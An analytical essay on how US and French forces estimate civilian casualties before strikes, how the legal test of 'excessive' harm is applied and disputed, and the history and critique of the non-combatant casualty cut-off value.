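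The estimate therefore depends on how the building is classified. Commanders decide its predominant function, and if it serves only military purposes, the procedure stops treating it as a collateral concern. The exchange's contribution would then fall from 100 to zero, with the same people inside. The treaty's proportionality rule has no exception for civilians inside a military objective, so a commander who knows about them must still weigh the harm to them.

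Human shields are civilians whose presence is supposed to deter an attack. The instruction treats people who volunteer for this as participants in the fighting, so they add nothing to the estimate. Each person whom the enemy has forced into place, or whose willingness is unknown, adds one to the estimate, because the casualty factor doesn't apply to them. If four people of unknown willingness were at the target in the worked example, the night estimate would rise from 9 to 13.

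Under the Joint Chiefs' instruction, specialist agencies model toxic clouds, floods and similar hazards, and analysts add the resulting casualties to the total. The exception is a hazardous site near the target that the attack should not affect. The agency models what would happen if the weapon missed and hit the site, and the analyst attaches the result as a note without adding it to the estimate. In a hypothetical case, a weapon has a 1% chance of hitting a chemical plant, and a hit would cause 2,000 casualties. The average harm would be 20 casualties, more than twice the 9 in the worked example. A sum weighted by probability would include those 20. Under the instruction, the commander instead sees the full 2,000 in a note, and the staff leave them out of the figure they compare with the limit.

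### What the estimate leaves out

The method doesn't account for civilians whose presence nobody can predict, such as people walking down the street or passing in cars. It assumes weapons work as designed, so it excludes malfunctions and mistakes in delivery. Forces don't have to use it for some direct-fire weapons, such as tank guns, because the Joint Chiefs consider it impractical there, but proportionality still applies to those weapons. The method doesn't limit the right of self-defence, and commanders aren't allowed to use it as the sole reason to delay an attack on a time-sensitive target.

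The estimate leaves out some known dangers. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that debris thrown by a blast has injured bystanders in real operations, but the 2009 version of their instruction does not account for debris because its effects had not yet been worked out. The estimate also leaves out most later harm. The instruction calls for special consideration of secondary effects when a target could release toxic substances or cause environmental damage, but the basic formula counts only people in the affected floor space, so it excludes patients who die a week later because a hospital has lost its electricity.

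The casualty formula's largest omission may be the risk of misidentifying the target. In a note to question 1, the Joint Chiefs report that most recent incidents of collateral damage resulted from misidentification. The formula assumes that the identification is right, so it counts the neighbours but not the person under attack. If the staff are 90% certain that a man is a fighter, the 10% chance that he is a civilian adds 0.1 to the average number of civilian casualties, which the formula leaves out.

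The Joint Chiefs insist that staff treat the results as estimates, which "should never be portrayed as an expected 'casualty count'". They also tell commanders that the values are not ground truth. This warning is easy to forget because the worksheet produces a whole number, which is then compared with another whole number.

The errors run in both directions. Rounding up, applying the full factor to a whole building and counting everyone in a dual-use site all raise the estimate, while leaving out passers-by, malfunctions and shielded buildings lowers it. Nobody can tell from the rules alone which effect is stronger.

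### What changed after 2009

A 2012 version replaced the 2009 instruction, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised it again in December 2015, using lessons from Iraq, Afghanistan, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State. The five questions and five levels remained, but several of the changes affect who is counted.

For large dual-use facilities, the 2015 revision added a way to calculate the percentage of the site an attack would affect. If the attack on the telephone exchange affected a fifth of the building, this could reduce the estimate from 100 to 20. The lower estimate is more realistic if the people are spread evenly, but the change removes a safety margin that the older rule provided when nobody knew where they were.

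The revision also changed how staff count involuntary shields and added "unwitting" ones, people who may not know that the enemy is using them as cover. Staff may now consider whether measures to reduce the weapon's effects would protect either group. If so, a shield who once added one casualty to the estimate may now add less, or nothing. A similar change applies to toxic hazards.

The Joint Chiefs also rewrote question 1, because positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates collateral damage. This division of labour is sensible, but it further separates the casualty estimate from doubts about the target. The 2015 version's contents list shows separate tables of casualty factors for three classes of weapon, so the simple choice between 1.0 and 0.25 may have changed.

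Later versions are harder to examine. Defense Daily, an American trade publication, describes the next one, version C, as classified. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites version E, dated 31 July 2024, which implies a version D in between.

The syllabus shows that the 2009 structure is still in use. The five-day course has a lesson on each of the five levels, and the longest, on Level 5, takes three hours. Students complete 28 practical exercises, then must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam or repeat the course. Eleven schools teach the same material, including one run by NATO and others in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands, which means much of the alliance learns the same method.

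Students can take the practical exam with an electronic worksheet, or with a calculator and an extra fifteen minutes. They learn about automated estimation software only after the exams, and the lesson doesn't count towards their qualification. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Defense Daily that the method is neither an algorithm nor a computer program, and that the software needs input from trained analysts. But the casualty formula is easy to program, since every step after the inputs is arithmetic. Judgement is needed mostly for the inputs, such as what a building is for and how many people are inside.

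### The French version

French forces use a closely related method. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by CICDE, the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, sets out the same five levels and describes the method as fully interoperable with those of the United States and NATO. If a target fails one criterion at a level, the analyst must go on to the next level. This rule makes explicit the worst-case logic of the American procedure.

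In French doctrine, the risk to civilians stays the same from Level 1 to Level 4 because the restrictions on the attack increase. The Defence Staff in Paris sets this risk as a percentage for each theatre of operations, and the text gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% as examples. If 200 people were all exposed to exactly the permitted risk, the average number of casualties would be 20 at 10% and 0.2 at 0.1%, and the assessment could stop before Level 5 in both cases.

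Each French level also corresponds to a rank in the chain of command, and a more senior person must decide on riskier attacks. The American instruction ties the decision at Level 5 to a casualty limit, but CICDE sets no such number. CICDE also says that the estimate neither authorises nor prohibits an attack.

Under the French rules on human shields, analysts leave volunteers who take a direct part in hostilities out of the estimate, because they lose their protection, but must count civilians who gather somewhere to discourage an attack without obstructing enemy forces, who remain protected. The American rules don't make this distinction. A French analyst could therefore count everyone in a crowd protesting on a bridge, while an American analyst using the 2009 rules might count no one.

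CICDE also discusses indirect harm, using the example of a power plant that supplies a hospital. Staff must make a particular effort to estimate such consequences, but the publication gives no method.

### How accurate are the estimates?

In *Guest Post*, a summary of his research for the website Lawfare, McNeal argues that commentators misunderstand American practice and overlook the rigorous steps the military takes to avoid civilian casualties. The exams and worksheets support him on the rigor, because they show that trained analysts should reach similar numbers from the same facts. Those numbers can still be inaccurate, even when the procedure is rigorous.

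To test accuracy, researchers would have to compare many estimates with what happened. A 2010 study for the Joint Staff recommended using real-world data in this way. A 2018 follow-up, quoted in Defense Daily, found that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data". It noted that calibration might reveal where the method underestimates casualties, and where it overestimates them and holds commanders back unnecessarily.

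Larry Lewis, who worked on both studies, told Defense Daily in January 2021 that the comparison still had not happened because nobody was responsible for it and it had no dedicated funding. He also described a systematic problem in which strikes on buildings caused civilian casualties that no one had anticipated during approval. The Department of Defense had released nothing on whether its estimation software reduced casualties.

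Casualties are also difficult to count after an attack, which makes the estimates harder to check. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022) examines how the Pentagon investigates civilian harm. Congress requested the assessment, and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, based it on military records and more than 80 interviews. Lewis is a co-author, so it is not entirely independent of the earlier criticism.

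In a study of operations in Afghanistan in 2010, assessments from aerial video missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where ground investigators later found them. If staff estimated zero civilian casualties for 100 attacks and were wrong about 21, a check that relied only on video and missed casualties at the same rate would reveal two of the errors. The estimates would appear 98% accurate when the true figure was 79%. The 21 Afghan cases were not a random sample of attacks, so the miss rate may not apply elsewhere.

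McNerney and colleagues also compare official death tolls for 2019 with those of outside organisations.

| Civilian deaths in US operations, 2019 | US military | Outside organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | 21 | 490 to 1,118 |
| Afghanistan | 108 | 559 |

The outside figures are also uncertain. Those for Syria come from Airwars, a British organisation that gathers local news and social media reports, and their wide range reflects doubts about many incidents. Neither column measures how accurate the casualty estimates were, since both count deaths after the fact. But if two counts of the same events differ by a factor of at least 23, nobody can use either to calibrate a formula without first finding out why they differ.

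Part of the explanation is that military sources such as aircraft and drones can detect a few casualties in the open or in vehicles, but are poor at detecting people under a collapsed roof, according to McNerney and colleagues. The casualty formula deals largely with people inside buildings, so it is hardest to check in the cases it mainly covers. Reports from outside the military accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified between 2015 and 2017.

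A strike in west Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how the inputs to an estimate can go wrong. US forces attacked two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building and killed 101 civilians sheltering at the bottom. According to the military's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Planners made no collateral damage estimate just before the strike, because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops and earlier observation suggested that few civilians were present. The investigating officer concluded that the general who approved the attack would have refused if he had known about the people inside. John Emery, a scholar who has written about the ethics of such estimates, told Defense Daily that the military had been negligent and that the danger was foreseeable.

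Nobody did the casualty calculation, so the formula was not at fault. But using it might not have helped much, because a standard density describes ordinary life and these people were hiding from a battle. At the invented night-time density in the worked example, the formula would estimate 101 people only for a building with almost 34,000 square feet of floor space.

The Pentagon has since made it somewhat easier to compare estimates with results. A 2019 instruction requires staff to assess collateral damage after an attack and compare it with their earlier estimate. McNerney and colleagues found that in practice staff are unlikely to do this unless someone has already noticed damage outside the target. They recommended a short standard report on every suspected case of civilian harm, preferably within 24 hours, that would record whether staff had anticipated the harm. These reports would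 help explain the attacks that went wrong, but to calibrate the formula, researchers would also need reliable counts from attacks in which nobody reported harm.

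## When is expected civilian harm excessive?

The casualty estimate gives the commander a figure for expected civilian harm, which the commander must weigh against the anticipated military advantage. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks in which that harm would be "excessive" in relation to the advantage, but it doesn't define "excessive" or set a ratio between the two.

The drafters seem to have chosen the word "excessive" quickly. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* relays one expert's account that delegates wanted an alternative to "proportionate", a Professor Kalshoven suggested "excessive", and they kept it without much discussion. The report, by ICRC legal adviser Gisel, covers a 2016 meeting in Quebec of about 20 military, government and academic experts. The meeting's rules forbid revealing who said what, so Gisel presents the experts'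 arguments without naming them.

Even states that wanted an exchange rate between civilian deaths and military advantage would struggle to write one. Advantage can be captured ground, a dead commander or a disrupted radio network, and its value depends on the war. The experts in Quebec agreed that destroying a tank can be worth more in one conflict than in another. Most also held that every civilian life counts equally in every conflict. If both are true, the number of civilian deaths that destroying a tank can justify must vary between conflicts.

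### What the rule fixes

The attacker must make the judgement before the attack, using the information reasonably available then. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set out the test in 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. An attack fails it if a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of that information, could have expected excessive casualties. An attacker therefore can't use ignorance as an excuse if a reasonable check of the available information would have revealed the risk.

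A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor proposed that this person be a "reasonable military commander". The committee expected commanders with different training and experience to disagree about close cases but mostly to agree when harm was clearly disproportionate. In Quebec, one expert considered the judgement inherently subjective. Others replied that the rule binds the state as well as the officer, so an army that leaves the decision to someone too inexperienced to make it is still responsible for the result.

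The advantage must be military, which excludes purely political gains such as pushing the enemy to negotiate. It must also be "concrete and direct", which the experts took to exclude hope and speculation. Some would reduce an uncertain advantage according to its likelihood. If a commander's death is worth 8 points and there is a 50% chance that he is in the building, they would count the advantage as 4 points. But they would ignore a huge but extremely unlikely gain. An ordinary expected-value calculation has no such cut-off, since a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 50 million points still adds 50 points.

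Military manuals and court decisions are clearer about extreme cases than about those in between. Gisel cites two examples from the manuals. Bombing a refugee camp because the refugees knit socks for soldiers would plainly be excessive, while striking an ammunition dump beside a farmer ploughing a field would not. In the Galić case, the judges found that shelling a crowd of about 200 at a football tournament would be excessive even though a significant number of soldiers were there. In 2010, German prosecutors reviewing an air strike on fuel tankers in Afghanistan concluded that even dozens of expected civilian casualties would not have been out of proportion to destroying the tankers and killing senior Taliban.

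Criminal cases are also an imperfect guide because the statute of the International Criminal Court punishes only harm that is "clearly excessive". An attack can therefore violate the treaty without being a crime under that statute.

### What counts as military advantage?

Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether an attacker may count the safety of its own troops when judging if expected civilian harm is excessive. In *Proportionality in Military Force*, Bohrer and Osiel distinguish three positions among ethicists. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin put the protection of soldiers first, Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer give priority to civilians of every nationality, and David Luban values all lives equally. Bohrer and Osiel think international law gives no clear answer.

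Most of the experts in Quebec would count the safety of troops under fire as a military advantage, so destroying a tank that is about to shoot at them is worth more than destroying the same tank when it is idle. Many would not count troops' safety in a planned attack. They argued that the troops would be just as safe if the attack never took place. Their stronger argument was that an attacker could otherwise justify more civilian deaths by exposing more soldiers.

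They applied the first argument to a hypothetical raid in which planners have rejected an air strike as disproportionate and sent special forces instead, but the enemy discovers the raid. No expert thought the danger to the troops made the air strike lawful, because calling off the raid would protect them just as well.

Another dispute is over how much military action to count when weighing advantage against civilian harm. Many states, including Australia, declared when they joined the Protocol that they assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. For example, the Allies bombed the Pas de Calais in 1944 mainly to make the Germans expect a landing there, and the advantage of those raids is hard to see if each is judged alone. But the experts insisted that "the attack as a whole" must be a finite operation. If it meant the whole war, the value of victory could seem to outweigh any number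 of civilian deaths.

Suppose an attacker accepts at most one expected civilian casualty per point of military advantage. Destroying one of ten airfields is worth 1 point and would cause 2 casualties, so each strike fails the test on its own. Destroying all ten would give the attacker control of the air, worth 40 points, and cause 20 casualties, so the operation as a whole passes. A careless planner might credit every strike with the full 40 points but count only that strike's casualties. Each strike could then cause 40 casualties and still pass, allowing 400 in total. The ICRC requires harm and advantage to be assessed on the same scale, so an attacker who counts the advantage of the whole operation must also count all its harm.

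### What counts as civilian harm?

The treaty requires the advantage to be "concrete and direct" but does not restrict which harm counts in the same way. According to Gisel, the drafting conference also rejected attempts to count only harm in the immediate vicinity of the target. The ICRC concludes that attackers must consider foreseeable indirect harm. The US manual excludes some economic effects, such as the jobs lost when an attack destroys a tank factory.

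Most of the remaining disagreement is about how far ahead an attacker can foresee harm. One scholar suggests days and weeks ahead, but not months and years. For example, an attack on a power station might kill 3 people at once, 10 hospital patients within a week, and 30 more people over the following year as clinics and water pumps fail. The relevant harm would be 3, 13 or 43 deaths, depending on the cut-off. The casualty estimate would normally include only the first 3.

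Most of the experts also said that an attacker should not lower its estimate of the expected harm to account for repairs that aid agencies might make. Otherwise, better relief work would let an attacker justify more destruction.

Judges and other lawyers have disagreed about whether to add up the harm from separate attacks. In the 2000 Kupreškić case, an ICTY trial chamber suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together break the law. The committee on the NATO bombing replied a few months later that lawful attacks don't become a crime merely because there are many of them.

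The committee's view holds when harm and advantage simply add up, because if each attack gains at least *w* points of advantage per casualty, so does any group of them. The trial chamber's concern makes sense when they don't add up this way. For example, losing a town's last clinic is worse than losing its first, and destroying a tenth bridge may gain little if nine are already down.

Human shields raise the separate question of whether the enemy's wrongdoing reduces the weight of a civilian's death. The 2009 US collateral damage procedure counts people the enemy has forced to act as shields but not volunteers. The first edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, in 2015, seemed to imply that harm to shields of either kind could never make an attack disproportionate. Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual* describes how a December 2016 revision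 abandoned that position and restored ordinary protection to involuntary shields. Under the revision, commanders could consider the defender's responsibility when judging whether harm to volunteers was excessive.

The article objects that attackers are still fully responsible for choosing to kill human shields, even though the defenders are responsible for using them. The British manual seems to support a discount, because it says that the enemy's unlawful activity "may be taken into account". On the article's reading, that passage is advice to courts about past attacks, not permission for future ones. Attackers can also seldom tell who has volunteered, so a discount for volunteers would either rarely apply or apply to the wrong people.

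### How can anyone compare the two sides?

A common view is that civilian lives and military advantage are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Suppose a commander can't decide whether four expected civilian deaths are excessive for the advantage of destroying a bridge. If the two sides were equal on one scale, reducing the deaths to three would settle the matter. But three deaths may seem just as hard to judge, which suggests that the two sides weren't equal to begin with. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It is not conclusive, because a common scale may exist and the commander may be unsure where the two sides fall on it.

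Even if civilian harm and military advantage can't be measured on a common scale, commanders can still judge extreme cases confidently, as with the refugees knitting socks. This view fits the manuals well. The main objection is that a commander's decisions imply an exchange rate even if the commander doesn't believe in one. Someone who accepts four deaths for a 12-point target but refuses six has valued each death at between 2 and 3 points. If the next decision doesn't have to fit that range, civilians in one town may receive much less protection than those in another.

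Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the interests of civilians should prevail in hard cases, where there is reason to hesitate, so a commander should not attack. But the outcome then depends on how readily the commander hesitates, and a more confident officer will go ahead with attacks that others would refuse.

A rough ratio would be more consistent. Luban's theory comes close to one. *Proportionality in Military Force* explains that the theory lets soldiers transfer risk to civilians at a ratio of no more than one to one. An expert in Quebec described a pilot who could fly low, at some personal risk, and cause five civilian deaths, or fly high in safety and cause seven. Flying high adds two deaths and saves at most one life, so Luban's limit would rule it out. The expert also ruled it out, but without using a ratio, by assuming that the target justified no more than five deaths.

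The best argument for a ratio is that soldiers can know the rule in advance and others can check whether they followed it. A ratio is also most plausible when both the harm and the advantage are measured in lives. Even then, the obvious number can be hard to accept. Several experts would count preventing an attack on civilians as an advantage. A few others had doubts, and one objection was that it would be inconceivable to accept 3,000 to 4,000 incidental civilian casualties to stop an attack like that of 11 September 2001. Most targets also offer an advantage that nobody can express in lives. Bohrer and Osiel add that Luban assumes soldiers can reliably assess the risks to themselves and others, which is realistic for the headquarters planning an operation but not for troops in a firefight.

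Some armed forces use a grid that rates harm and advantage as low, medium or high, which is less precise than a ratio. High harm for a low advantage is immediately considered excessive, and other combinations may go to a senior officer. Many of the experts found these grids useful for supporting a decision, but not for replacing one. A grid also does not define where "medium" ends and "high" begins.

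The remaining account treats "excessive" as a standard of good decision-making. Its supporters compare targeting decisions to court verdicts, which people trust partly because of the procedures that protect a fair trial. They argue that scenario training, legal advice and a written justification can similarly lead commanders towards reasonable decisions, even when there is no formula. This account also explains why two commanders may reach different answers without either breaking the law.

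A careful process can still approve a terrible attack. One expert in Quebec argued that reasonableness can't be the only criterion, because judges also have to apply legal definitions and criteria. Gisel records a more specific danger in American practice, where staff take every feasible precaution first and assess proportionality last. By then, they may assume that whatever harm they couldn't prevent is acceptable. Good procedure therefore needs an independent view of what is excessive, even if that view comes only from the clear cases.

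### A court tries a number

The ICTY tried a numerical rule in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose forces shelled four towns in the Krajina region in August 1995. The trial judges had to infer the gunners' targets from the craters. According to the ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, the judges assumed that any shell landing within 200 metres of a legitimate target had been fired at it, and treated shells that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

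This 200-metre standard was a threshold for deciding whether the gunners had aimed at civilians, which is a question of distinction. It didn't test proportionality, because it didn't compare harm with advantage. But it shows that a court demands evidence for a numerical threshold. If one in ten lawfully aimed shells missed by more than 200 metres, 1,000 lawful shots would produce 100 apparent violations. The standard's reliability therefore depended on the evidence about how accurate the guns were.

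The Appeals Chamber found nothing in the trial judgement to suggest a 200-metre margin of error, and held unanimously that the trial chamber had been wrong to derive the standard, according to the presiding judge's summary, published by the ICTY. Outside experts had already objected to the chamber that military practice had no such limit, according to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal. The appeal judges disagreed about much of the rest of the case, and the majority overturned the convictions.

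The trial judges had also found an attack excessive, without using a number. Croatian forces had shelled an apartment building where they believed the Krajina Serb leader, Milan Martić, might be. The trial judges thought that the shelling could disrupt his movements and command, but that the chance of hitting him was very slight and the risk to civilians significant. On appeal, the majority objected that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the comparative military advantage or made findings on the resulting damage or casualties. Two judges dissented.

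The first objection is fair, since nobody can call harm excessive without saying what it is being compared with. The second is less convincing, because the rule concerns expected harm, and actual casualties are only evidence of what an attacker should have expected. The appeal therefore left later courts with no number and little guidance on how to explain a judgement without one.

### How far do experts agree?

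The lack of a formula would matter less if specialists agreed on what "excessive" means. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do in an experiment with legal and moral experts from 11 countries, military officers from two countries, and lay people. Participants read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much collateral harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

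The researchers tested whether the experts' answers converged, whether they responded to relevant facts, and whether they resisted bias. Experts and officers understood the principle in the abstract and, unlike lay people, did well at responding to relevant facts. But neither group's answers converged to a reasonable degree.

Those two findings are compatible. Suppose one officer accepts up to 2 civilian deaths for an ordinary target and 6 for an important one, while another accepts up to 20 and 60. Both triple their limit for the important target, but the second officer's limits are ten times the first's.

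Nationality also mattered. A summary by the Israel Democracy Institute reports that the level of agreement differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Similarly, some of the experts in Quebec had heard radically different answers to the same scenario from different armed forces.

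In another experiment, reported in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, 331 lawyers and legal academics answered questions about targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgements also responded to legally relevant facts, but were correlated with their ideological preferences. The correlation doesn't prove that ideology caused the answers, but it is a reason to doubt that more legal training would remove the disagreement.

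Critics of such surveys argued on Just Security that proportionality requires a judgement made before the attack, from the commander's position, and that surveys encourage people to judge attacks by their effects. The researcher whose surveys they criticised replied there that she wanted to learn what people make of harm that has already happened, not to train them to think like commanders. The criticism has less force against *Unreliable Protection*, which asked how much harm would be legitimate. A participant with a short scenario still has no staff, intelligence file or lawyer to consult. Such help might bring answers closer together, but two scenarios can't show by how much.

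*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, argues that experts who disagree so widely may be unable to give practical guidance. It proposes viewing proportionality through virtue ethics, which evaluates the character of the person who decides. This resembles the account based on good decision-making and has the same difficulty, which is that two conscientious commanders may still set limits of 6 and 60.

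### What is there for a model to learn?

To train a model to judge proportionality from examples, a developer needs recorded answers for it to copy. Suppose five experts give the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept for the same target, and their answers are 0, 2, 5, 10 and 50. If the developer penalises the square of each error, the model will settle near the average, 13.4. If the developer penalises the absolute size of each error, it will settle on the middle answer, 5. Without the expert who said 50, the average falls to 4.25. None of these figures is a view the experts share, and changing the panel or the penalty changes the answer by a factor of about three.

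A model could still learn what the experts agree on. All five would refuse to attack at 60 expected civilian deaths, and experts generally accept more harm for a more valuable target. The model might therefore judge clear cases correctly, but the examples can't settle how much harm is excessive for a given target.

One army's records might be more consistent, because its officers are trained to the same standards. According to Gisel, technologically advanced forces usually document their targeting decisions. A model fitted to one army's documents would learn that army's habits. But the experts in Quebec heard the argument that the legal standard can't depend on an army's own policy, since a force that habitually disregarded civilians could then lawfully keep doing so. A model trained on that force's approvals would reproduce that disregard.

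Even when experts disagree widely about a case, there may be a right answer, and some of them may be wrong. But a training set doesn't identify which ones, so a model has no single expert standard to learn. Whoever selects the examples has to decide whose judgement counts, and therefore how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, which the treaty left open.

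## What does a fixed casualty limit do to that judgement?

Until 2018, American commanders used a casualty limit alongside the legal test. This limit, which US documents call the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV), is the number of estimated civilian casualties above which an attack needs higher approval. The treaty does not require such a limit or give it any legal effect.

In their 2009 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff define the limit as the casualty estimate above which the regional commander must send the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless the rules of engagement delegate the decision. Those rules also set the limit for each operation. If the estimate is at or below the limit, staff rate the attack "low" and the command can approve it.

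The limit therefore determines who decides on an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. An attack expected to hurt five people is below a limit of ten but may still be disproportionate if the gain is trivial, and an attack above the limit may be lawful. The Joint Chiefs state that the estimation method does not change anyone's obligations under the law of war. They also list other reasons to refer a target to a higher authority, such as political consequences or environmental harm.

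But they call the limit the "primary decision aid" at this stage. Their quick guide to the procedure has a yes-or-no entry for whether the estimate is at or below the limit, and none for whether the harm would be excessive.

### From a missed strike to a number

Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily how the limits began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, the crew of an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. A military lawyer refused to allow a strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians. Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, was sure they were bodyguards but couldn't prove it, and Omar drove away.

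Several months later, US Central Command held a conference to set casualty limits in advance. In Gersten's account, the aim was to stop lawyers and other doubters from overruling commanders. If the limit was six and there were four bystanders, the commander could go ahead. Live drone video now let people far from the battlefield watch a target and object to a strike. This is one participant's recollection, and Gersten is critical of the limits, but it suggests that the limits served as permissions from the start.

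The reported limits varied widely. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon intelligence analyst, gave the threshold for the 2003 invasion of Iraq as 30, according to Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought it was worth killing*. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reproduces a Senate question that gives it as 50. Most of the later figures come from unnamed officials in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) and from the writer Nick McDonell in the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian casualties are not inevitable* (2017).

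| Where and when | Reported limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Defense Daily, Business Insider |
| Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Most targets during much of the Obama administration | 0 | Defense Daily |
| Parts of Iraq and Syria, from late 2015 | Up to 10, sometimes more | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2017 | 0 | Los Angeles Times |

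A limit of zero is stricter than it sounds, because rounding up means that even an estimate of 0.1 casualties needs higher approval.

The limit varied partly for political reasons. According to McDonell, it was zero in Afghanistan because civilian casualties damaged relations with the Afghan government, whereas Iraq's government was asking for more aggressive support. In the campaign against Islamic State, officials described a sliding scale based on the target's value and location. A higher limit might apply to a single city block for a few hours. Gersten recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

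Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reports that the coalition also moved the power to approve riskier strikes from the head of Central Command to the task force commander or his deputy. A Pentagon spokesman said that the standards for protecting civilians had not changed and that delegation made the coalition faster. Even so, requests for "higher approval" now went fewer levels up the chain of command, so the check was less independent than before.

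### Removal, and what came next

The Pentagon stopped using casualty limits in 2018 and removed them from the collateral damage instruction. A spokesman told Defense Daily that they had been neither effective nor useful. Some allies had used such limits in coalition operations, and Israel reportedly used them in Gaza, according to Dorsey.

No public number replaced the limit. Garlasco, by then an adviser to the Dutch organisation PAX, said that civilian harm mitigation had taken its place, a cycle of training, planning, tracking casualties, investigating them, making amends and applying the lessons. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme along these lines, which called for mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing risks more deeply before an attack. Myers (2023) reported in *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* that orders for the whole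 department followed in December 2023.

Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. By August, criticism of civilian deaths had made a partial restoration possible, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

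Mitigation does much that a limit can't, such as improving the information behind an estimate. But it depends on staff, databases and money, which a government can cut, and it doesn't set a fixed point at which a commander must ask someone else.

### A check or a permission?

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, defended the limits in Defense Daily as a "forcing mechanism". Without one, she argued, nothing makes commanders discuss, before a campaign begins, what civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, thought pilots and commanders far from the ground particularly needed such checks. He said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better under lower limits.

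That evidence may not show that the limits caused the difference. Armed forces tend to set low limits where they are already careful, or where the fighting is less urban. Mosul would probably have been more dangerous for civilians than rural Afghanistan under any limit.

Military critics considered the limits too strict. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero goes far beyond what the law requires and prolongs wars, which gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Gersten thought that a preset number could not account for the confusion and split-second timing of combat.

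Gersten also described asking for permission to exceed the limit, for example when he needed 15. He said that General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, agreed "100 times out of 100". Even if that is accurate, the need for permission may have prevented some strikes, because an officer who has to ask a general will probably drop the weaker cases first. Those cases would not appear in a count of refusals.

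Legal critics worry more about what happens below the limit. Dorsey argues that the limit turns civilian harm into a numerical tolerance and encourages commanders to rubber-stamp any strike within it. In a later article, *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026), she argues that relying too heavily on computational models may displace contextual judgement and normalise civilian harm. This could happen through anchoring, the tendency to judge a quantity against the first number one sees. With a limit of ten, for example, seven expected casualties may seem few to a commander who would otherwise think them many.

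Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, takes a position between the two sides. He rejects the accusation that using the limit is a war crime, because the International Criminal Court's statute requires a guilty state of mind. But he insists that commanders must not apply the limit "presumptively" or "conclusively", so an estimate of eight casualties under a limit of ten should not even create a presumption that the attack is proportionate.

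The 2009 instruction is consistent with Graham's view, so Dorsey's criticism is weak as an account of the written rule, though stronger as an account of how people used it. Garlasco said that killing up to 29 people in a strike on Saddam Hussein was "not a problem", and Gersten remembered a number designed to make lawyers stand down. The limit could well have made commanders more cautious about strikes above it and less cautious about those below. Which effect was greater depends on how many proposed strikes fell on each side of the limit, and the Pentagon has not published those figures.

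Poor estimates are also a problem for both sides. Garlasco recalled using old census figures in 2003 and concluded that a limit is of little use if nobody can trust the estimate it applies to. Woods drew the opposite conclusion, saying he would worry less about losing the limits if the estimates were properly calibrated. He is right that unreliable estimates make outside scrutiny more valuable, but a limit triggers scrutiny only if the estimate is high enough. Before the 2017 Mosul strike that killed more than 100 civilians, planners had no fresh estimate to compare with a limit.

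### The limit as an aggregation rule

As an aggregation rule, the limit is a threshold on one quantity. An attack needs higher approval when the casualty estimate *c* exceeds the limit *L*.

Under this rule, whether an attack needs referral does not depend on its military advantage. Suppose the limit is 10 casualties and two attacks each have an estimate of 9, one against a target worth 2 points and the other against a target worth 40. Neither needs referral. An attack with an estimate of 11 against the 40-point target needs referral, although it is much easier to justify than the attack on the 2-point target. Proportionality still applies to all three, but a higher authority reviews only the last.

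A casualty limit is a poor guide to what an attack will achieve, because a limit of 30 would be the same whether the chance of hitting the leader was 90% or 1%. Human Rights Watch found that all fifty acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders in the 2003 campaign failed to kill their targets, while killing and injuring dozens of civilians. The planners had relied on satellite phone signals that located a caller only to within 100 metres.

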